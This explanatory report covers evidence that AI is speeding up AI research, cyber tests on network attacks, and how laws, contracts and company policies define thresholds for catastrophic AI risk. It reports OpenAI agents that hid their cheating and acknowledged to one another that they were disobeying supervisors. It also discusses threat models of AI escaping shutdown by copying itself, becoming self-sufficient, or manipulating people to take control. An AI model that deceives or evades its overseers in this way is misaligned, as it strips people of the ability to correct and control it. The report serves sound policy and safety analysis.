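Anthropic let METR examine its internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study in which a small team reviewed employee surveys, data on computing and staffing, and scores for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

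The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After a year at that rate, Anthropic would be about 11 months ahead of its old trend, even if no single model's score had jumped. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4, which would put developers about five months ahead of the old trend after a year.

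METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

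Small differences in wording also matter when an estimate is close to a round number. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

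The same scores could also reflect one jump. In Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year, which puts it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, which came out later and scored lower, was only about one point above the line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A replot in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits the data well with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. With so few models, it is hard to say how much of the 1.9 comes from the jump and how much from the steeper slope.

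A more serious challenge is that coding agents may not be the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger points out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when coding agents weren't yet good enough to explain it. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps both companies got the same one-time benefit from training models to reason, and Anthropic got it later. The published scores aren't enough to tell whether this is right, but METR's unpublished evidence may be.

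Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the study, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace. The calculation in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes roughly like this, with illustrative numbers:

1. Suppose a model's index score normally rises 14 points a year, with 7 from better software and 7 from more computing.
2. To gain 28 points while computing grows as before, software has to contribute 21. Software progress must therefore triple.
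3. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour, because progress depends on its square root.
4. Easy improvements run out sooner at the faster pace, so the gain must keep growing. Cotra's rough estimate for now is tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally reported about a twelvefold gain. The two figures agree surprisingly well, but staff may again be overestimating their gains, and the third step depends on the disputed trade-off between labour and computing. The calculation shows that a twofold acceleration would be a much bigger change inside the laboratory than it sounds, but it isn't independent evidence that the acceleration has happened.

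By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, though some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

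The two findings don't directly conflict. METR studied Anthropic's models and Google studied its own development process, and the companies may use AI differently or have reached the same point at different times. The two indexes also contain different tests. The findings would conflict only if someone treated Anthropic's figure as the industry-wide rate, but METR's figure for all developers was much lower.

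In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. This differs in emphasis from the October report, but both could be right. If research is getting harder, AI might provide much of each year's progress while only maintaining the earlier pace. The laboratory may also have changed after October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of how often it releases models.

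### Two jumps in hacking ability

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. It was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws. Calling Mythos a leap in "hacking" hides this difference, which matters to defenders because they may have little time to fix a flaw once an attacker knows of it.

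In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) obtained results from a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with good security and no deliberately planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how AISI tested whether models with their cyber safeguards switched off could find and use a route through the network on their own.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest successful run cost about $50. AISI noted in its blog post on the results that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave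 the models extra starting access, so the test was somewhat easier than intended.

A pass-or-fail result like this makes the change look larger than it was, because a 50-step task can hide steady improvement. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in a row would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 76%. Suppose the attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, and Sol's true success rate was 5%. Sol would then already have substantial hacking ability, getting about 86% of steps right, compared with at least 98.6% for Astra.

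The scoring can't account for all of the change, though. On those assumptions, mistakes per step fell from about 14% to 1.4% or less, a tenfold drop. Halving the mistakes roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, so a tenfold drop means more than three doublings. At METR's rate of one doubling every 129 days, that would take about 14 months, but Sol was already in use in July and Astra came out in September.

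This estimate is fragile because it relies on a guess about Sol's success rate, and because real agents can recover from mistakes. Sol might also have lacked a single skill that the whole attack required. Epoch measured Mythos's jump in months, but nobody can do that here because the network is new and there is no earlier trend to compare against. There was at least some warning, since Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat AISI's smaller, weakly defended network in April, several months before any model beat the harder one.

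### Surprise is not the same as a jump

AISI admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scored 18 months of forecasts, shows why such surprise can be misleading as evidence that AI progress is sudden.

Todd found that superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These groups were all forecasting the same technology, so a group's surprise depends partly on what it expected and doesn't prove that progress was sudden.

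A forecast can be badly wrong even when growth is steady. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 expected time horizons to keep doubling every seven months, but they doubled steadily every 129 days instead. After 18 months, horizons would be about 19 times as long, when the forecaster had expected about 6 times.

Revenue is a real example. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. In an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of revenue increased, total growth sped up without either company needing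 to grow faster.

Todd had also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. A percentage score can rise quickly when many questions have similar difficulty, so this miss doesn't show a jump in underlying ability either. A leap from a low score straight to 94% would be much better evidence of a discontinuity than a steady climb through intermediate scores, which would suggest fast progress.

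Surprise is better evidence of a change in pace when the forecast was about the pace itself. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These people already expected fast growth, so an estimate of nearly 2 times is evidence that something changed. It doesn't establish whether AI caused the change or whether the pace will keep rising.

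### Measurements that could settle it

The feedback described in the economic models should make progress keep accelerating as AI does more of the research, whereas a one-time improvement in training should raise the rate of progress once and then leave it steady. Several measurements could help distinguish the two, or show whether an apparent jump is real.

| Measurement | Result favouring gradual progress | Result favouring sudden progress |
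|---|---|---|
| time horizons on new tasks lasting weeks | each doubling takes about as long as the last | doublings get shorter, or one model is years ahead of trend |
| capability indexes that include unreleased models | the slope stays near its new level or falls back | the slope keeps rising without faster growth in computing |
| progress at several companies | each speeds up once, at its own time | each keeps speeding up as AI takes over more research |
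| steps completed in simulated cyberattacks | older models got most of the way | older models failed at the first steps, and the next model did everything |
| research teams randomly assigned weaker or stronger AI | stronger AI helps only a little more | each new model adds more than the last |

The random assignment would be especially useful because it could show what AI contributes. An index can show that progress has sped up, but not how much of the speedup is due to AI, because a company may also have changed its staff, methods and computing in the same year.

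It will also take time to tell from an index whether progress is accelerating. Suppose an index is rising by 28 points a year, twice Epoch's earlier rate. Over the next three months it will gain 7 points if the pace stays constant and about 7.6 if the pace is doubling every year, a difference too small to detect reliably. After a year the gains would be 28 and about 40 points, which should be easy to tell apart if the tests are still hard enough to measure them.

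## Which thresholds matter for catastrophic risk, and how laws and contracts define them

A government that needs a year to find out whether AI progress is accelerating may find out too late to act. Lawmakers and companies therefore try to define in advance the threshold at which a rule starts to apply. Tool, agent, general AI and superintelligence are obvious candidates for thresholds because people often associate each with a particular danger.

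| Stage | Danger people expect | What the danger depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | people misuse it, for instance to design weapons | how much the help adds to what they could already do |
| AI agents | people lose control of what the system does | what the agent can reach, and whether anyone is watching |
| AGI | AI replaces human workers on a large scale | which jobs AI can do from start to finish, and at what price |
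| Superintelligence | nobody can stop the system | whether people can still shut it down and manage without it |

The conditions in the last column can arise at almost any stage, whereas Morris and colleagues expected dangers to appear in roughly the order of their AI levels.

### Dangers that arrive out of order

A narrow tool can give dangerous help. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, describes an experiment with a small company's drug-design software. The software couldn't hold a conversation or act on its own, and nobody would call it an AGI. It normally marked down any molecule that it predicted would be toxic. When the researchers made it reward toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. Nobody made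 any of them, and making a nerve agent is much harder than designing one.

A crude program can also do serious damage if it has wide access. In 2012, after a mistake in a software update, the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The program was dangerous because it could trade without anyone's approval and faster than the staff could work out what was wrong.

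Many attempts can also make up for a low success rate. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt and makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. Attempts on one network aren't really independent, because a defence that stops the first may stop the rest, but an attacker can try 1,000 different networks.

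People have already lost control of agents, while experts still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents were involved in the Hugging Face attack, though other accounts say hundreds. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. They were only trying to get answers to an assignment, so the episode was far from a catastrophe, but it had the main features of the danger people associate with much more advanced systems.

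The terms are a better guide to the worst outcomes, such as an AI takeover, than to misuse. An AI that is good only at hacking could cause a disaster, but to stay in power against human opposition it would also have to obtain money, keep its computers running and respond to whatever people tried next. A gap in its abilities would give people a way to resist. Generality therefore matters a great deal for a takeover. Performance does too, because people find it harder to judge the plans of a system that plans much better than they do.

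Even so, being superintelligent is different from being impossible to stop. People could switch off a superintelligence that ran in one well-guarded building, but they might be unable to switch off a much weaker system if it had copied itself to thousands of computers, or if hospitals and banks could no longer work without it.

### Automated research and adaptable AI

Toner suggests several milestones that people could name instead of AGI. One of them, AI that deserves moral consideration, is about how people should treat AI. Three others bear directly on catastrophic risk.

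Fully automated AI research and development could lead to an intelligence explosion. Evaluators would then have less time to test each model before a better one replaced it. Engineers who no longer took part in the work would also be less likely to notice that something had gone wrong. According to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*, OpenAI shifted to talking about AI capable of autonomous research around the time its chief executive, Sam Altman, played down the term AGI.

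A threshold of "fully" automated research may be too late. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, one step after another, and AI can do some of the steps almost instantly. If AI does 90 days' worth of the work, the project takes ten days, a tenfold speed-up. The speed-up is twentyfold at 95 days' worth and a hundredfold at 99. Waiting for experiments would reduce these gains, but research could become dangerously fast while people still did some of it.

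Measuring how much code AI writes won't detect this, because people may still be guiding most of the changes, as they were at DeepMind in October. A laboratory could learn more by comparing ordinary teams with teams that work for a month without AI and teams in which AI makes every decision after the first day. If the teams run by AI did about as well as the ordinary ones, people would no longer be contributing much.

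Toner's next milestone is AI as adaptable as people, which she thinks could cause massive and irrecoverable job losses. When machines took over work in the past, many workers moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. An AI that learned new jobs as quickly and cheaply as people do could take those tasks too.

How bad this would be depends partly on who owned the AI and how governments shared what it produced. AI could also remove a check on power. Dictators need soldiers and clerks, who can refuse to cooperate, but they would need far fewer of them if AI could do their jobs. An adaptable agent doing something harmful would also be more likely to get around unexpected obstacles.

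Writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, Ajeya Cotra thought agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. An employer could test whether this has changed by starting an AI and a new employee in the same job on the same day, in an office with no written procedures. The first week's results would mostly reflect what each already knew. The rate at which their mistakes and requests for help declined over several months would be much better evidence of adaptability.

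### An AI population that doesn't need people

Cotra proposed the remaining milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, as a more concrete one than AGI. She defines it as a set of AI systems, with all the physical infrastructure that supports them, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

This would take a very wide range of abilities. The AIs would have to operate robots that repaired the power supply and the buildings around their chips. They might grow somewhat by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same hardware. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build new data centres and power stations. They would also have to survive geomagnetic storms and the pollution from their own factories.

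Self-sufficiency matters for extinction risk because an AI that still needed people would soon stop working if it killed everyone. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, but it would lose that reason once it was self-sufficient.

Reaching the milestone also depends on what people build. People might keep running power stations for years after AI could do it. Cotra considers this an advantage of her definition, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, with regulation and other obstacles delaying them by a couple of years at most. She thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

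Cotra suggests looking for early signs by asking how a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, would become self-sufficient, and then watching for those steps. She expects an ambiguous period when robots do most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the few remaining people are. Drills could reduce this ambiguity if the staff of a data centre stood back for a week and recorded what broke and what the robots repaired. The staff of the power station and the chip factory could then do the same, since a data centre running alone would show little if the factory could not run without people.

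Self-sufficiency is a poor trigger for precautions, though, because it comes too late. Cotra herself warns against waiting for it, since AI could take control while people still did essential physical work, perhaps by manipulating or coercing them. AI also doesn't need to be self-sufficient to help a terrorist design a virus, or to cause a catastrophe by pursuing some goal without caring whether it survives.

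### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, its rights covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. This was meant to prevent an investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI had promised to develop for everyone's benefit. But AGI was undefined, so a great deal of money could depend on how the board interpreted it.

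The two companies later agreed on the profit test, which Gizmodo describes as requiring a system that "can generate at least $100 billion in profits". The figure is precise but has little to do with intelligence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $100 billion in net income for 2024, mostly from advertising. A superhuman system might never qualify if its owner gave it away.

The word "can" is also a problem. Judging whether a system is able to earn the money requires forecasting its prices, customers and competitors, but if the system must already have earned it, it could qualify years after it became able to.

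OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposing interests, because an early declaration of AGI would have benefited OpenAI by limiting Microsoft's rights. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone would soon achieve AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract", and called self-declared AGI "benchmark hacking".

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI. These terms settled who would decide and made the decision less important, but the announcement didn't say what definition the panel would use.

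When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft's rights no longer depended on whether he was right, because OpenAI and Microsoft had already replaced the AGI clause with a date in 2032. The date is unrelated to what AI can do, but neither company can dispute when it arrives.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily stop work on other advanced AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. It has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

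The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's proposed ban changed within three weeks. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September, included any AI that could "match or exceed" people's mental abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill itself covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

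These small changes matter a lot. Anyone who accepted the argument in *Nature* that current models already have general intelligence would probably have to agree that these models match people across a broad range of tasks, so the summary's wording could have banned them immediately. The later wording sets a higher threshold, but it still seems closer to AGI than to superintelligence as Bostrom and other academics define it. If "human" means a typical person, a system slightly better than that person at 60% of tasks would meet the later threshold.

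A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This test is closer to the bill's stated purpose of preventing "machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Nobody can safely run the full test, so regulators would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, such as whether the system could break into networks, obtain money and avoid being shut down.

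The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits, and a company couldn't use one internally either. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe traits that include the capacity to:

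- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions.

Reason objects that this would outlaw the leading laboratories' existing AI. The best evidence for that objection comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". People could argue about whether the doubling in pace that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The bill also penalizes reckless, unintentional violations, so an engineer would need to know in advance which systems it covers.

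The sponsors could reply that a precursor has to appear before the danger does, so a useful list will always include systems that haven't yet done serious harm. They also want an immediate pause, so they would probably not mind that their bill affects the leading laboratories. But the pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies could then apply for a charter to build advanced AI. If the ban on precursors stayed in force, a model that was good at AI research could never qualify, however safe it was.

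The list also conflicts with some of Casar's hopes for AI. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But the drug-design software from 2022 could help design chemical weapons, and the same knowledge of toxicity made it useful for medicine. A ban on any system with the trait would prevent regulators from allowing the software under strict controls.

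Stan reports that the pause applies to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, a figure that the European Union's AI Act also uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The number of operations is easy to check from a developer's records, but the same number produces a more capable model every year. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, a model that takes 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would take about 0.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, which is below the limit.

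Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supported an AI agency and possibly a temporary pause but opposed a permanent American ban. Writing before the full text was available, he called the proposal naive about benchmarks and warned that authoritarians could manipulate its rules. He preferred a statement by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. It would let developers build systems of "greater combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. AI research could continue, with the burden of proof on the developer. Someone would still have to decide how to combine the three properties and how much evidence of control was enough.

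### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Casar also criticised companies for setting limits according to their own tolerance for risk, which he said is "not how this works in any other industry". Anthropic sets its limits this way, but one of them puts a number on the bill's idea of greatly accelerating research.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the threshold at two average years of progress in one year, measured by growth in the effective compute behind the world's most capable model. Anthropic put average growth between 2018 and 2024 at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in a year. Either observed or projected growth at that rate would meet it.

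In August 2026, Anthropic said AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The two statements are consistent because the second is mainly a forecast.

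A good argument for including forecasts is that confirming a change takes time. Suppose research doubles in speed on 1 January and the company needs 12 months of data to be sure. By the time it confirms the change, it will have made progress that would have taken two years at the old speed. A forecast could trigger precautions before any of that progress happened, though some precautions would turn out to be unnecessary.

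The drawback is that the company makes the forecast itself, from data that outsiders mostly can't see. It also has mixed motives. A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose serious risks, but investors may be pleased to hear that its research is speeding up. Outsiders could judge such announcements better if each came with a probability and a date, such as a 70% chance of two years' progress by next November. After several such forecasts, anyone could check whether the company was usually right.

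Other companies have separated early signs from later proof. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gave two ways to reach its highest level for self-improvement. The early sign was an agent that worked as a superhuman research scientist, and the later proof was a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of the same year distinguished AI that had substantially accelerated progress from AI that could do all the work of a research team.

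### Clear, hard to game, or early

None of the contract, the bill and Anthropic's policy contains a threshold that does well on clarity, resistance to gaming and timing.

| Threshold | Clarity | How people could game it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in profit | high for profits already earned, low for possible ones | by arguing about forecasts or which product earned the money | probably late, and never for a dangerous system that earns little |
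| the bill's definition of superintelligence | low, because it leaves open whom to compare and how | by choosing favourable tests or training a model to do badly on them | late, if the danger comes from a few abilities |
| the bill's precursor traits | low, because of words like "greatly" and "could lead to" | officials could apply them to almost any capable system | early, and perhaps already past |
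| 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training | high | by using better methods or training just below the limit | before release, but less useful each year |
| Anthropic's twofold acceleration | fairly high for past progress, lower for forecasts | by adjusting the forecast or rewriting the policy | early if the forecast is honest |

The clearest thresholds are amounts of money or computing, which are only loosely related to danger. Thresholds that track danger more closely require more judgement, and whoever makes that judgement usually stands to gain from a particular answer. An independent panel helps with this conflict of interest, but only if its members have a definition to apply and can see the evidence.

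An uncertain early sign would be a safer basis for an inspection than for a prison sentence. A company that expected its research to double in speed might have to admit outside evaluators and give them the unredacted data. Stopping the work would require a more specific finding, for example that a model had broken out of a realistic test network without help. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced a year before the ban, would give the Department of Energy a programme for evaluating advanced AI. The programme could produce such findings if its tests were ready before the models they were meant to evaluate.
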